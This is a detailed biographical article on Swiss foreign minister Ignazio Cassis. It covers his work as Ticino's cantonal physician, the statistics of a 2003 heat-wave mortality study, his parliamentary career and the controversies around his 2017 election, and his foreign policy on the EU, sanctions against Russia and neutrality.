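# Ignazio Cassis: from cantonal physician in Ticino to Swiss foreign minister

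## Doctor and cantonal physician, 1987 to 2008

Ignazio Cassis (born 13 April 1961) is a Swiss doctor and politician who has headed the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), the foreign ministry, since 1 November 2017. He belongs to the centre-right party FDP.The Liberals (FDP) and comes from Sessa in the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino. In 2026 he is also Vice President of the Confederation. From 1996 to 2008 he was Ticino's cantonal physician, the doctor who directs a canton's public-health measures. He had worked in medicine for nearly two decades when he entered the national parliament in 2007.

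Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, has seven members of equal rank and no prime minister. The members decide together, and each heads one department. The Federal Assembly, the two chambers of parliament sitting together, elects them and also elects one of them as President of the Confederation for a single year. The president chairs the Federal Council but has no power over the other six. The office rotates by seniority, and the Vice President normally becomes president the next year. In *Portrait of Ignazio Cassis*, the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs attributes his presidency in 2022 to this "seniority principle". The president for 2026, Guy Parmelin, will leave the government at the end of the year, according to Euronews' *Switzerland's president says he will quit government at end of year* (2026). Parliament will elect his successor on 9 December, according to Swissinfo's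 *Candidates line up to replace Swiss government minister Parmelin* (2026).

A canton is one of Switzerland's 26 member states, with its own constitution, parliament and government. Cantons run most of the health system, so a cantonal health post carries real authority. Ticino lies on the southern slope of the Alps, bordering Italy, and had about 317,000 inhabitants in 2004. It is the only canton where Italian is the sole official language. Most Swiss people speak German, and most of the rest speak French. Swiss presidents seldom come from Ticino. When Cassis's turn came, VerbanoNews (2021) counted him as the fifth president from the canton and the first Italian-speaking one in 24 years.

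### Training

Cassis received his medical degree from the University of Zurich in 1987. From 1988 to 1996 he was an assistant doctor in surgery, then internal medicine, and then social and preventive medicine, where he made his career. He completed a Master of Public Health in Geneva in 1996 and a doctoral thesis in Lausanne in 1997. In 1998 the Swiss Medical Association (FMH) awarded him specialist titles in internal medicine and in prevention and public health.

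These dates come from his official curriculum vitae, the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Ignazio Cassis, Federal Councillor*. Other accounts differ in minor ways. The department's shorter portrait dates the doctorate to 1996 and his start as cantonal physician to 1997, while some biographies date the doctorate to 1998. For the cantonal post, the Federal Council's *Ignazio Cassis* gives 1996, as the CV does.

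### The office of cantonal physician

Ticino has had a cantonal physician since 1924. Cassis co-wrote a 247-page history of the office with Ivo Giuletti, which is listed in the Biblioteca cantonale di Bellinzona's catalogue *Sanità in Ticino* (2023).

Ticino's cantonal health act, the *Legge sulla promozione della salute e il coordinamento sanitario* (1989), makes the cantonal physician responsible for overseeing public health and the practice of the health professions, and for coordinating the district and school doctors. He is automatically a member of the commission that examines patients' complaints, which is chaired by a judge. If a doctor wants to disclose something a patient told him in confidence and the patient has not agreed, the cantonal physician decides whether to allow it after hearing the patient. He can also order an autopsy if he has good reason to suspect an infectious disease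 or if the cause of death is in doubt.

The cantonal physician's strongest powers concern epidemics. He can ban events, close schools and private businesses, and forbid people to enter or leave a building. He can also require a vaccination certificate for admission to a school or employment in a hospital. Anyone affected may appeal to the cantonal administrative court, but the order stays in force during the appeal. He can only propose compulsory vaccination, and the cantonal government decides. The article on closures carries no amendment note in the 2025 text of the act, so Cassis held those powers in the same form. The neighbouring article, on isolating infectious patients by force if necessary, got its present wording in January 2009, after he had left.

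Under the federal ordinance *Dichiarazione delle malattie trasmissibili per l'uomo*, doctors must report cases of listed infectious diseases to the cantonal physician of the canton where the patient lives. In December 2007, towards the end of Cassis's time in the post, the federal authorities put a new epidemics act out for consultation. One aim was to give the office of cantonal physician more weight, according to the *Rapporto esplicativo* (2007) on the draft.

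By August 2004 the cantonal physician's office had 23 titles in its series of public-health reports, eight of them still in preparation. Cassis was an author of 20. The series covers hepatitis B vaccination in middle schools, tuberculosis, methadone treatment, flu vaccination of hospital staff, the quality of homes for the elderly and, in number 23, the heat.

### The summer of 2003

In 2003 Switzerland had its highest temperatures since systematic records began in 1864, and deaths rose sharply in several European countries. Ticino's hospitals and old people's homes reported nothing unusual to the health authorities, but the ambulance services reported more calls. For the next year the local media debated whether the heat had killed elderly people in the canton, often from a rough comparison with 2002.

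The final death figures, which arrived in mid-2004, gave the cantonal health department better data. *La mortalità estiva in Ticino nel 2003* (Cerutti, Tereanu and colleagues, 2004), published through the cantonal physician's office, presented a first analysis. *Temperature related mortality and ambulance service interventions during the heat waves* (Cerutti, Tereanu and colleagues, 2006) followed as a journal article. Cassis is the last-named author of both, a position medical papers usually reserve for the head of the unit. The lead author, Bernard Cerutti, worked in Cassis's office.

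The team first plotted daily deaths against the daily average temperature in Lugano, the canton's largest urban area, and found that deaths began to rise more steeply at around 23 to 24 °C. They then defined a heat wave as three or more days averaging over 24 °C, with no drop below that lasting more than a day, and added the three days after it ended, because deaths fall off slowly. That gave three heat waves: 9 to 30 June, 8 to 26 July and 2 to 20 August. For each, they compared deaths with the number expected from the summers of 2000 to 2002. For ambulance calls, they had comparison data only from 2001 and 2002.

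| | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, whole population, 9–30 June | 156 | 187 | +20% |
| Deaths, aged 65 and over, 9–30 June | 131 | 152 | +16% |
| Deaths, whole population, June–August | 651 | 665 | +2% |
| Deaths, aged 65 and over, June–August | 550 | 558 | +1% |
| Ambulance calls, aged 65 and over, 9–30 June | 155 | 234 | +51% |
| Ambulance calls, aged 65 and over, June–August | 648 | 711 | +10% |

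Deaths over the whole summer were therefore close to normal. For June, the two publications contradict each other, although their death counts are the same. In the 2004 report, the June excess is statistically significant for the whole population but not for the elderly, while in the 2006 article it is the reverse.

The cause seems to be a statistical error in the later version. Independent deaths roughly follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. With 156 deaths expected, the standard deviation is √156, or about 12.5, and 95% of the time the count should fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, or between about 131 and 181. The observed 187 is outside that range. For the elderly, the same calculation gives a range of about 109 to 153, and the observed 152 is just inside it. Both results match the 2004 conclusions.

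For the article, the team entered rates per 100,000 inhabitants instead of raw counts to allow for a growing and ageing population. That is a reasonable aim, but a rate does not have the same variance as a count. Ticino had 315,616 inhabitants, so treating the rate as a count makes the interval about 1.8 (√3.16) times its proper width. For people aged 65 and over, who numbered only 56,920, it makes the interval about 0.75 times its proper width. Applying these two factors gives intervals of roughly 112 to 200 and 114 to 148, close to the article's 111 to 200 and 114 to 149.

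The 2004 reading therefore looks sounder, even though the other one appeared in a journal. The canton probably had extra deaths in June, and the figure for the elderly is borderline. Subtracting deaths among the elderly from the total leaves 35 among people under 65, against 25 expected. These numbers are small, but they fit the guess in both texts that the heat brought forward the deaths of some relatively young people with chronic illnesses, an effect epidemiologists call "harvesting".

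The ambulance figures are firmer, since the excess in calls is statistically significant by either method, both for June and for the whole summer. The 2004 report estimates 63 extra calls over the summer at about 600 francs each, with a margin of error that puts the total cost between 6,000 and 69,600 francs.

The team's interpretation of those calls is more doubtful. They suggested that the emergency services had responded well and so kept deaths down, but they had no data on what happened to the patients. They found that days with many calls were not clearly days with many deaths (a correlation of 0.23, which could easily be chance), and took this as a hint that the ambulances had coped. The result would be much the same if the people who died had never called an ambulance, a possibility the article itself raises, citing research in London.

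Cerutti and colleagues also listed reasons why the heat might have done little harm in Ticino. Temperatures stayed below the French extremes, the air was dry, the canton has no very large city to trap heat at night, and its people are used to warm summers and keep close ties with family and neighbours. They cited a home alarm system they called "rather widespread", but this reason looks weak because the 2004 report put the number of subscribers at about 1,600, equal to less than 3% of the population over 65. The argument that residents are used to warm summers also looks weaker now. *Explorative Assessment of the Temperature–Mortality Association to Support Health-Based Heat-Warning Thresholds*, a national study of the warm seasons from 2003 to 2016, found no major differences between seven Swiss regions in the effect of heat on deaths.

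Künzli (2006) raised a more general objection in *The Aftermath of a Heat Wave*, an editorial in the same volume of the journal that cites the Ticino study, warning that "negative findings" from too little data can persuade policy makers and the public that heat waves need no preparation. Three baseline summers in a small canton is little data. The team acknowledged this, and also that it had no data on causes of death and had assumed a constant underlying death rate.

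In the 2004 report from Cassis's office, Cerutti and colleagues expected that the fall in deaths from cold would probably exceed any rise in deaths from a warming climate, but said this was no reason to cut back on protecting people at risk. Among other measures, they suggested a telephone hotline, a relative or neighbour to check on each vulnerable person, and procedures for spotting patients at risk in homes without air conditioning. They also wanted Ticino to rebuild its heat alarm using at least five years of local data.

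### Federal commissions and the first digital projects

Cassis joined a federal advisory commission in 1991, while still an assistant doctor and well before he ran anything in Ticino, and stayed until 1999. His English CV lists it as the Federal Commission for Sexual Health. The German version, *Ignazio Cassis, Bundesrat*, from the Eidgenössisches Departement für auswärtige Angelegenheiten, lists it as the Federal Commission for AIDS Issues, which gives a better idea of what a young doctor in preventive medicine was doing there in the 1990s. From 1997 to 2005 he sat on the federal commission on drugs, a subject he also dealt with in Ticino, where his office was studying methadone treatment.

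From 2001 to 2009 he was president of Public Health Switzerland, a national association. He also served on a task force of the cantons on coordinating advanced medicine (2000 to 2003) and on a national commission on prevention and health promotion (2005 to 2007). These advisory and representative posts gave him no power to order measures such as school closures, but they made him known outside Ticino, whose language, Italian, most of his colleagues did not speak.

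The digital work started in Ticino too. *Rete sanitaria* (2000) discussed whether a "health network" might be an opportunity. It appeared that September in the column that the cantonal physician edited in the local medical journal, Tribuna Medica Ticinese, and began by noting that health care costs had grown from 5.7% of Swiss GDP in 1970 to more than 10% in 1999. Two years later, *Sperimentazione della carta sanitaria* (Della Santa, Benvenuti and Cassis, 2002) presented a feasibility study for a trial of a patient smart card. In March 2003 the canton decreed a credit of one million francs for the next phase of the project, including the trial. The trial took place in and around Lugano.

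HealthManagement's *Health cards in the canton of Tessin*, an article that lists Cassis's e-mail address as a contact, estimates that an electronic patient file takes ten to fifteen years to put into practice, partly because many health workers were not yet at ease with computers. That estimate was about right, or even optimistic, since the canton was still writing rules for a pilot in Cantone Ticino's *Regolamento concernente il progetto pilota di Rete sanitaria* (2012), four years after Cassis had stepped down as cantonal physician.

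This experience is the most likely reason why Cassis was on the steering group for a national eHealth strategy, which his CV dates to 2005 and 2006. The Federal Council formally ordered the strategy in January 2006 as part of its plans for an "information society". A draft, the Bundesamt für Gesundheit's *Nationale Strategie „eHealth”* (2006), was ready that December. The imprint of the final version, the Bundesamt für Gesundheit's *Strategie „eHealth” Schweiz* (2007), lists him as the member for Ticino, alongside officials from the federal health and communications offices and from other cantons. His seat on the steering group is weak evidence of personal influence, and the Ticino card is better evidence of his own interest in the subject.

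The Federal Council approved the strategy for 2007 to 2015, which emphasized quality and efficiency rather than scattered pilot projects like the one in Lugano (HealthManagement, 2008). The final text is dated 27 June 2007. Cassis, still cantonal physician, had joined the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, a little over three weeks earlier.

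## Health politician in parliament and the election of 2017

Cassis first held political office in April 2004, when he joined the communal council, the local legislature, of Collina d'Oro, a municipality near Lugano. He stayed for ten years. In April 2007, Laura Sadis, a Liberal member of the National Council, won a seat in Ticino's cantonal government, according to VareseNews' *Il nuovo Governo ticinese* (2007). When a National Council member leaves mid-term, the seat normally passes to a runner-up on the same party's list. Cassis took over from Sadis on 4 June 2007, according to the official gazette, Feuille fédérale's *Assemblée fédérale* (2007). Ticino's voters elected him that autumn and re-elected him in 2011 and 2015.

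### Committee and party posts

In parliament, Cassis mostly worked on health policy, the field he knew. In December 2007, after less than six months on the committee for science, education and culture, he moved to the Social Security and Health Committee. This committee examines bills on subjects such as health insurance and pensions before the full chamber votes. He became its vice-president in November 2013 and its president on 10 December 2015.

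Three weeks earlier, he had become president of the FDP's parliamentary group, which brings together the party's members in both chambers. He had been a vice-president of the group since December 2011 and defeated Christian Wasserfallen, a National Councillor from Bern, for the post, according to the FDP. From the end of 2015 he led both his party in parliament and the committee responsible for the sector in which he had spent his working life.

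He had less experience in foreign policy. He was a deputy member of parliament's EFTA/EU delegation from the end of 2007, its president in 2010 and 2011, and an ordinary member until December 2015. The delegation maintains contacts with the European Parliament and with parliamentarians from the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose members are Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. His CV from the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs also lists a seat on the delegation to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide association of parliaments, and the deputy presidency of cross-party friendship groups for Israel and Poland. These posts gave him contacts abroad but no responsibility for negotiations.

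### "Krankencassis"

Switzerland has a militia parliament, whose members sit part-time and may keep other jobs and paid or unpaid mandates. They must declare these interests, and the parliamentary services publish the list. Cassis's entry was long. He was vice-president of the Swiss Medical Association from 2008, the year he stopped being cantonal physician, until 2012. He was then president of CURAVIVA, the national association of care homes and social institutions, from 2012 to 2017, and of curafutura, an association of health insurers, from 2013 to 2017. In 2012 and 2013 he also sat on the board of Ticino's public hospitals.

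These organisations have different interests. Insurers pay doctors and hospitals and part of the cost of nursing home care, so Cassis, who spoke for both the homes and the insurers, was not simply a lobbyist for one side. But almost every question before the health committee probably affected at least one of his organisations.

The dispute broke out in the press in January 2016, within a month of his becoming committee president. Caroni (2025) sets out both sides in *Interessenbindung der Parlamentarier zu Krankenkassen*, an entry in the University of Bern's chronicle of Swiss politics. Pierre-Yves Maillard, the Social Democrat in charge of health in the canton of Vaud, and party colleagues from French-speaking Switzerland argued that parliament should exclude representatives of health insurers, just as it already excluded the heads of the federal railways, the post office, the telecoms company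 Swisscom and the public broadcaster. They considered the insurers' position similar because everyone in Switzerland must buy basic insurance, the state regulates the market heavily and the insurers carry out a public task. They also found it unacceptable that Cassis led a parliamentary group, the health committee and an insurers' association at once, and they blamed the insurers' power in parliament for blocking reform.

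Cassis replied that members of a militia parliament naturally belong to other organisations and bring those organisations' interests into its work. He added that his post at curafutura did not depend on his seat. The right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) said the Social Democrats were merely mourning their proposal for a single public health insurer, which voters had rejected in 2014.

The SVP's remark concerns the critics' motives and does not address their argument. Cassis's own reply is better, but it explains only why a member of parliament may have ties to insurers. The more specific complaint was that such a member should not preside over the committee that deals with them. As for the claim that the post did not depend on his seat, Cassis had already been on the health committee for more than five years when curafutura made him its president, and an association looking for influence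 would hardly have overlooked that.

The critics' comparison also has a weakness, because the Confederation owns the railways and the post office, so their heads would be helping to supervise their own employer, whereas health insurers are private. In August 2016 the newspaper Basler Zeitung went through the published list and found that doctors' interests were clearly better represented in the National Council than those of insurers. We can learn little about Cassis from such a count, though, since it measures how many ties there are and not how much power the people with those ties hold.

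Cassis kept his posts, and in the next year's election he still had the nickname "Krankencassis", a pun on *Krankenkasse*, the German word for a health insurer.

### The vacancy of 2017

On 14 June 2017 Didier Burkhalter, the foreign minister and one of the FDP's two members of the Federal Council, announced that he would leave at the end of October. He had told his party only about two hours earlier. The larger parties divide the seven seats by an unwritten agreement, and hardly anyone disputed the FDP's claim to this one, so the contest was over which Liberal would get it.

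Ticino had a strong claim to the seat. It had not had a member of the Federal Council since Flavio Cotti left in 1999, while French-speaking Switzerland would still have two members without Burkhalter. Fulvio Pelli, a former president of the FDP, warned that Ticino would probably have to wait another ten years if it missed this chance (Bühlmann, 2025, *Bundesratsersatzwahl 2017*). The claim also had some legal basis, since Article 175 of the constitution calls for appropriate representation of regions and languages. *Communications concernant la procédure pour l'élection au Conseil fédéral* (Assemblée fédérale, 2017) lists the article among the legal bases of the election. The article has no similar provision for women, although the FDP had not had a woman in the government since 1989 and its women's section was demanding one.

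Laura Sadis, whose seat Cassis had taken over ten years earlier, could have met both claims, but on 1 August the FDP in Ticino put forward only Cassis. It wanted to avoid splitting the vote between two Ticino candidates, and Bühlmann thinks that Sadis's long absence from national politics also counted against her. Geneva then nominated Pierre Maudet, a 39-year-old member of its cantonal government, and Vaud nominated Isabelle Moret, a National Councillor. On 1 September the FDP's parliamentary group decided, reportedly by 22 votes to 19, to put all three before parliament.

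Cassis was the favourite throughout. The Social Democrats' group leader, Roger Nordmann, described the three candidates as "two super-lobbyists and a hardliner in foreign policy", and the Lega, a right-wing party in Cassis's own canton, also disliked his links with the insurers. The SVP backed him early. It judged the candidates mainly on their attitude to a framework agreement with the European Union, a planned treaty on how Switzerland would adopt EU rules and settle disputes about them. Maudet was the most pro-European of the three, and Cassis had promised to press the "reset button" in the talks.

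A ranking of members of parliament in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung had placed Cassis on the left edge of the FDP, and he had moved only slightly towards its centre since becoming group president. The SVP nevertheless considered him the closest of the three candidates to its own views.

### The vote of 20 September

The ballot is secret, and a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes to win. In the first two rounds, members of parliament may vote for any eligible person. From the third round on, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out each time.

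| | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignazio Cassis | 109 | 125 | +16 |
| Pierre Maudet | 62 | 90 | +28 |
| Isabelle Moret | 55 | 28 | −27 |
| Others | 16 | 1 | −15 |
| Valid votes | 242 | 244 | +2 |
| Votes needed | 122 | 123 | +1 |
| Blank ballots | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Cassis won in the second round with two votes more than he needed to avoid a third.

Before the vote, commentators had expected the three-way ticket to help Cassis by dividing his opponents, but the results only partly support this. Maudet and Moret together won 117 votes in the first round against his 109. However, the winner needed an absolute majority, so a split among his opponents could not by itself elect him, and in the second round he won 125 votes against 119 for everyone else combined. The split may still have helped him indirectly, because a single opponent would have had more time to win over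 waverers.

Bühlmann reports that, according to the press, a few SVP members who had first voted for Moret switched to Cassis in the second round, while most Social Democrats moved to Maudet to stop Cassis. The totals are consistent with this but cannot confirm it, since the ballot is secret. Maudet gained more votes between the rounds than Cassis did, so the attempt to block the favourite was fairly successful, though it fell just short. Bühlmann suspects that the two blank ballots came from the Lega's two members, who wanted someone from Ticino but not Cassis.

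The SVP, with about 70 seats, was the only party to recommend Cassis alone. The FDP and the small Green Liberal party endorsed all three candidates, the Greens backed Moret, another small centre party backed Maudet, and the Social Democrats and Christian Democrats made no recommendation. Even if every SVP member voted for him, Cassis needed more than 50 other votes, and Ticino's claim to a seat gave members of the centre parties a reason to vote for him. The president of the Christian Democrats, Gerhard Pfister, had supported that claim early on. Still, with a margin of two, Cassis could not have won without the SVP. Its president, Albert Rösti, remarked afterwards that Cassis knew whom he had to thank.

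In his acceptance speech, Cassis also thanked those who had voted against him. He quoted the revolutionary socialist Rosa Luxemburg, who wrote that freedom is the freedom of those who think differently, which visibly pleased the left. The Social Democrats then had to explain why they had preferred Maudet to a woman. They said they would have supported Sadis if the FDP had nominated her.

Later in September the Federal Council gave Cassis the foreign ministry, which Burkhalter was leaving. His knowledge would have been most useful in the Federal Department of Home Affairs, which is responsible for health. But before the election Cassis had said that it might not be a good idea for someone with his connections to take that department. He had defended those connections as normal for a member of parliament, but he accepted that they could be a problem for a minister. Bühlmann counts the remark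 among the likely reasons why the other six members kept their departments.

### The Italian passport

Cassis was born in Ticino to Italian parents and became Swiss at 15. In August 2017, during the campaign, he announced that he had given up his Italian citizenship. No law required this, because the constitution opens the Federal Council to all adult Swiss citizens with political rights, including those with a second nationality, according to Le News' *Geneva councillor Pierre Maudet ready to give up French nationality* (2017).

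Cassis called the decision personal and spontaneous and denied that political pressure had played any part. Critics found this hard to believe, because several SVP politicians had repeatedly questioned his loyalty. In *Can Elected Politicians Have Two Passports?*, Piccoli quotes the Christian Democrat Christophe Darbellay, who called it "pathetic to give up one's identity". Most Swiss living abroad have two nationalities, and Ariane Rustichelli, the director of the Organisation of the Swiss Abroad, said the step implied that dual nationals were not fully Swiss. She also told Swissinfo that a second passport could even make some negotiations with other countries easier.

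Maudet, who had French nationality through his father, said he would give it up if the Federal Council saw a problem, especially if he were to run foreign affairs or defence.

The political scientist Rainer Bauböck, whom Piccoli also quotes, accepted the worry about divided loyalty but thought renunciation went too far. He argued that elected officials have a mandate to represent the citizens of one state, so they should not vote in another country or use a citizen's privileges there while in office. But renunciation lasts for life, well beyond a term of office. This seems the most convincing objection to what Cassis did, since not using his second citizenship while in office would have given Switzerland the same assurance. It is impossible to establish whether the decision won him votes, but it earned him applause on the right, where he turned out to need nearly every vote he could get.

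In December 2017 the National Council declined to make his choice a rule, rejecting by 127 votes to 47 a motion by the Lega's Lorenzo Quadri to bar dual nationals from the government, according to The Local's *Swiss parliament rejects bill calling for ban on dual nationals in government* (2017).

### ProTell

The second controversy came after the election and did him more harm. ProTell, an association that campaigns for liberal gun laws, had asked all three candidates for their views and invited them to join. Cassis answered that he would be glad to, and joined on 11 September, nine days before the vote and one day before the parliamentary groups began to question the candidates. The news came out on 14 October, after he had been designated foreign minister.

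Cassis's membership of ProTell raised a foreign policy problem because the group was fighting Switzerland's adoption of a stricter EU firearms directive. If Switzerland had refused to adopt it, the country could have lost its place in the Schengen area, where people travel without passport checks. Cassis had always supported Schengen and Switzerland's bilateral treaties with the EU. Pfister, who had backed Ticino's claim, now said that membership of ProTell was incompatible with a seat in the Federal Council.

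Cassis first indicated that he was reviewing his memberships. Two days later, on Monday 16 October, the Federal Chancellery announced that he had left ProTell and a similar group in Ticino, Libertà e valori ("freedom and values"), according to Swissinfo's *Future Swiss foreign minister quits gun lobby groups*. Bernet (2025), in *Pro Tell und Cassis*, dates the exit to 17 October, which may be the day the newspapers reported it. The announcement attributed his departure to the public debate and the way others had exploited his membership, and did not describe joining as a mistake.

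His departure drew more criticism, this time from both the left and the right. Beat Arnold of the SVP doubted his backbone, saying he had wanted to please the right before the election and the left after it. The Social Democrat Silvia Schenker compared him to a flag in the wind. Joachim Eder, from Cassis's own party, called the affair a forgivable lapse under the pressure of the campaign.

ProTell's vice-president, Jean-Luc Addor, gave a kinder explanation, saying that Cassis had been active in Libertà e valori for years and sincerely believed in liberal gun laws. That may well be true, and it counts against the idea that he invented a conviction for the occasion, but it does not explain why he joined the national group that week. It also makes his departure harder to defend, because on Addor's account he gave up a group he had long belonged to as soon as it became awkward.

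## Foreign minister since 2017 and President in 2022

The FDFA, which Cassis took over from Burkhalter, protects Switzerland's interests abroad, manages relations with neighbouring countries and the EU, and provides services for Swiss citizens living abroad. In 2024 it had 5,352 full-time posts and expenses of 3.19 billion francs, according to the Federal Council.

A Swiss foreign minister can decide little without the other six members of the Federal Council, the country's government. He runs the embassies, travels, gives speeches, commissions reports and conducts negotiations, but the Council sets the negotiating mandate. The Council also decides on sanctions. Under the Embargo Act, it can adopt those of the UN or of Switzerland's main trading partners. Articles 184 and 185 of the constitution let it take further measures to protect the country's security and neutrality, according to *Switzerland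 adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022), a release from the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO).

Parliament can also stop Cassis, who likes to say that foreign policy is domestic policy. Swiss diplomats helped steer the negotiations on the non-binding UN migration pact, but in 2024 parliament refused to let Switzerland join it, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Aussenpolitischer Bericht 2025*.

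### Relations with the European Union

Cassis had promised to press the "reset button" on the framework agreement, and it occupied his first three and a half years in office. In May 2021 the Federal Council ended the talks because it considered the remaining differences too great, especially over the protection of Swiss wages and the rights of EU citizens in Switzerland.

A few weeks later he spoke in Basel, a city that depends on exports, at the summer event of the think tank metrobasel. When he returned on 24 August 2026, he recalled that in 2021 Basel had been annoyed and the EU very annoyed (Cassis, 2026, *Stability in turbulent times*). He had then described a three-phase plan: stabilise relations, find out what the EU would accept and what would survive at home, and then negotiate again. "We did exactly that," he told the audience. Officials held exploratory talks in 2022 and 2023,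 negotiated in 2024, and agreed on the substance by the end of that year. Switzerland has taken part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, again since the start of 2025. Both sides have now signed the agreements, and parliament has to decide on them.

The Federal Council's new approach of early 2022 was to settle the institutional questions separately in each agreement. According to *Jahresrückblick 2022* (Ammann, 2024), a review in the University of Bern's chronicle of Swiss politics, this bewildered many people, including EU representatives. That summer the press published letters between Maroš Šefčovič, a vice-president of the European Commission, and Livia Leu, the FDFA's state secretary. The letters showed that, a year after the break, the two sides were still unclear about each other's demands and red lines.

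Cassis could fairly answer that exploratory talks are meant to clear up that kind of confusion, and he can now point to signed agreements. But when he told the Basel audience that the Federal Council had ended the earlier talks, he conveniently did not mention that he had been the responsible minister for most of their final phase.

The agreements are still some way from taking effect. Cassis said earlier that parliament should begin its deliberations in March but that Swiss citizens would ultimately have to decide, Swissinfo reported. One threat passed on 14 June 2026, when voters rejected, by 54.79% to 45.21%, an initiative to keep the permanent population below 10 million, according to provisional results in Digital Watch's *Population cap proposal rejected by Swiss voters*. The initiative could have ended the free movement of people, and a "guillotine clause" would then have cancelled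 a set of older treaties with the EU. The Social Democrats read the result as support for stable relations with Europe. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, is more cautious. It thinks fear of the consequences united the initiative's opponents more than any shared aim. The vote is therefore a poor guide to how the new package would do.

### Four days in February 2022

Cassis became President of the Confederation in January 2022 and remained foreign minister. That month the Russian and American foreign ministers met in Geneva, and Cassis described the mood as friendly but focused. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

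The same day, Cassis announced that Switzerland would adopt the EU's new sanctions, but only as measures to stop people from using Switzerland to evade them. Banks could not do new business with the people listed, but those people's existing assets were not frozen. When journalists asked whether Switzerland was adopting the EU sanctions, he could not confirm that it was. Ammann and Magnin (2025), in *La neutralité suisse*, cite press reports that the Federal Council had no basis for approving specific sanctions because the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, had mistakenly failed to submit a formal request.

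If that is right, the original mistake was Parmelin's. But Cassis chaired the Federal Council and should have known what it had decided before he faced the press. In a confidential letter that leaked in April, a parliamentary oversight body criticised a group of senior officials for informing the government's security committee too late and in too little detail about the danger of an invasion. Cassis sat on that committee, and one of the officials was his state secretary.

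Pressure for full sanctions came from almost every side. FDP president Thierry Burkart demanded them, the EU's ambassador called for "courage and determination", and Bern had its largest peace demonstration since the Iraq war of 2003. At an extraordinary meeting on 28 February, the Federal Council adopted the EU's packages of 23 and 25 February. It froze the assets of 363 people, including Vladimir Putin, and four companies, and closed Swiss airspace to Russian flights.

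This was a collective decision, which the economics department had to put into law and Cassis, as President, had to explain. He read a statement in Italian, German and French, calling the step unique and difficult but compatible with neutrality. "Playing into the hands of an aggressor is not neutral," he said, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland backs full EU sanctions against Russia* (2022).

Newspapers mostly welcomed the decision but mocked how the Federal Council had reached it, and one called it a "Bernese pirouette". Cassis replied that the Council had seldom decided anything so important so quickly. It had first needed to find a way of following the EU as far as possible without violating neutrality. Four days is fast for seven ministers from four parties, but speed is a weaker defence of the news conference on the first day, where he seemed not to know the government's position.

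The SVP said that Switzerland was risking its neutrality, and Christoph Blocher, its most influential former minister, said the sanctions had made the country a party to the war. Most of the public disagreed. In a Gallup International poll published in late March, 50% considered the sanctions appropriate and another 34% wanted tougher ones.

### "Cooperative neutrality"

Cassis told the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that "neutrality does not mean indifference." In his answer to Blocher, he distinguished the law of neutrality from the policy of neutrality. The law is part of international law and bars a neutral state from taking sides militarily in a war, for example by supplying weapons to one side. The policy covers everything else a neutral state does to remain credible, including its stance on economic sanctions, and a government can adapt it from case to case.

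At the end of March he commissioned a new report on neutrality from his department, the FDFA, as the last one dated from 1993. A committee of the Council of States, the smaller chamber of parliament, also formally requested one. In May he opened the World Economic Forum in Davos as President and described the Swiss position as "cooperative neutrality", a term he said had arisen "relatively spontaneously". The Tages-Anzeiger objected that Switzerland needed no new adjective, especially since Cassis admitted the idea was not new. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung praised him for starting a real debate.

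That summer, the think tank foraus (2022) clarified the term to mean that Switzerland should form its positions independently and then cooperate with others to carry them out.

The FDFA's draft examined five models of neutrality, and the one Cassis favoured would have allowed closer cooperation with NATO and the EU. He also wanted to change the rules on re-exporting weapons. Countries that buy Swiss arms normally have to promise not to pass them on without Swiss consent, and in June the Federal Council had refused requests from Germany and Denmark to send Swiss-made armoured vehicles to Ukraine. Knellwolf, Gafner and Reichen (2022) reported in the newspaper Der Bund that his proposal would have allowed Denmark to send its 22 vehicles.

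The Federal Council discussed the draft on 31 August and again on 7 September. It then announced in *Federal Council holds discussion on neutrality* (2022) that the 1993 policy "remains valid" and left enough room for manoeuvre, and that the FDFA's report would be "adapted accordingly". The announcement did not mention cooperative neutrality. So his colleagues rejected his proposal without saying so explicitly, which the online magazine Republik called a bitter defeat.

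The Federal Council does not publish how its members vote. Knellwolf and colleagues assumed that the two Social Democrats saw no reason to abandon the "active neutrality" of former foreign minister Micheline Calmy-Rey, a party colleague, and that the two SVP members wanted a stricter neutrality. Those four would have been a majority. This is guesswork, but a later vote makes it more plausible. In March 2023 the Council of States voted 23 to 18 against Burkart's motion to loosen the re-export rules, with the left and the SVP voting together against the FDP.

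Some of Cassis's own staff had thought the timing was poor, because the war had no end in sight and Switzerland was about to join the UN Security Council for two years. Christa Markwalder, an FDP member of the National Council, sided with him and accused the other ministers of behaving as if the world had not changed.

The historian Sacha Zala, one of the outside experts on the report, thought the decision mattered less than it seemed, because every Federal Council interprets neutrality afresh. His view has some support, since on 7 September the Federal Council also approved a report that called for closer military cooperation with NATO, as Le News' *Swiss government announces wish to work more closely with NATO* (2022) reported. One of Cassis's main aims therefore survived under the old name, though the change to the arms rules did not.

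### The visit to Kyiv

Cassis had more freedom in representing Switzerland than in setting its policy. In July he and Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, hosted the Ukraine Recovery Conference in Lugano. Switzerland had planned it long before the invasion as a conference on reforms, then changed its subject. On 20 October he travelled to Kyiv to follow up on the conference.

Cassis met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Shmyhal and the foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba. They discussed Russian air strikes, the coming winter and how to apply the principles agreed in Lugano. The two sides signed a memorandum on digital cooperation and declarations of intent on missing persons and forensics, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *President Cassis meets President Zelenskyy and discusses Ukraine recovery* (2022). The German president had just postponed a trip to Kyiv for security reasons. Cassis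 said he had felt safe, but that "in a war zone, there is never no risk", according to Swissinfo's *‘Kyiv already feels cold’, says Swiss president on visit* (2022).

The agreements were modest, and the visit was mainly a gesture of support. The Ukrainian president's account, *Volodymyr Zelenskyy met with the President of Switzerland in Kyiv* (2022), gave it a meaning the Swiss government would not have chosen, stating that the visit "testifies to the impossibility of maintaining neutrality" in such times. Six days later the Federal Council adopted the revised report and confirmed that it would keep the neutrality practice of 1993.

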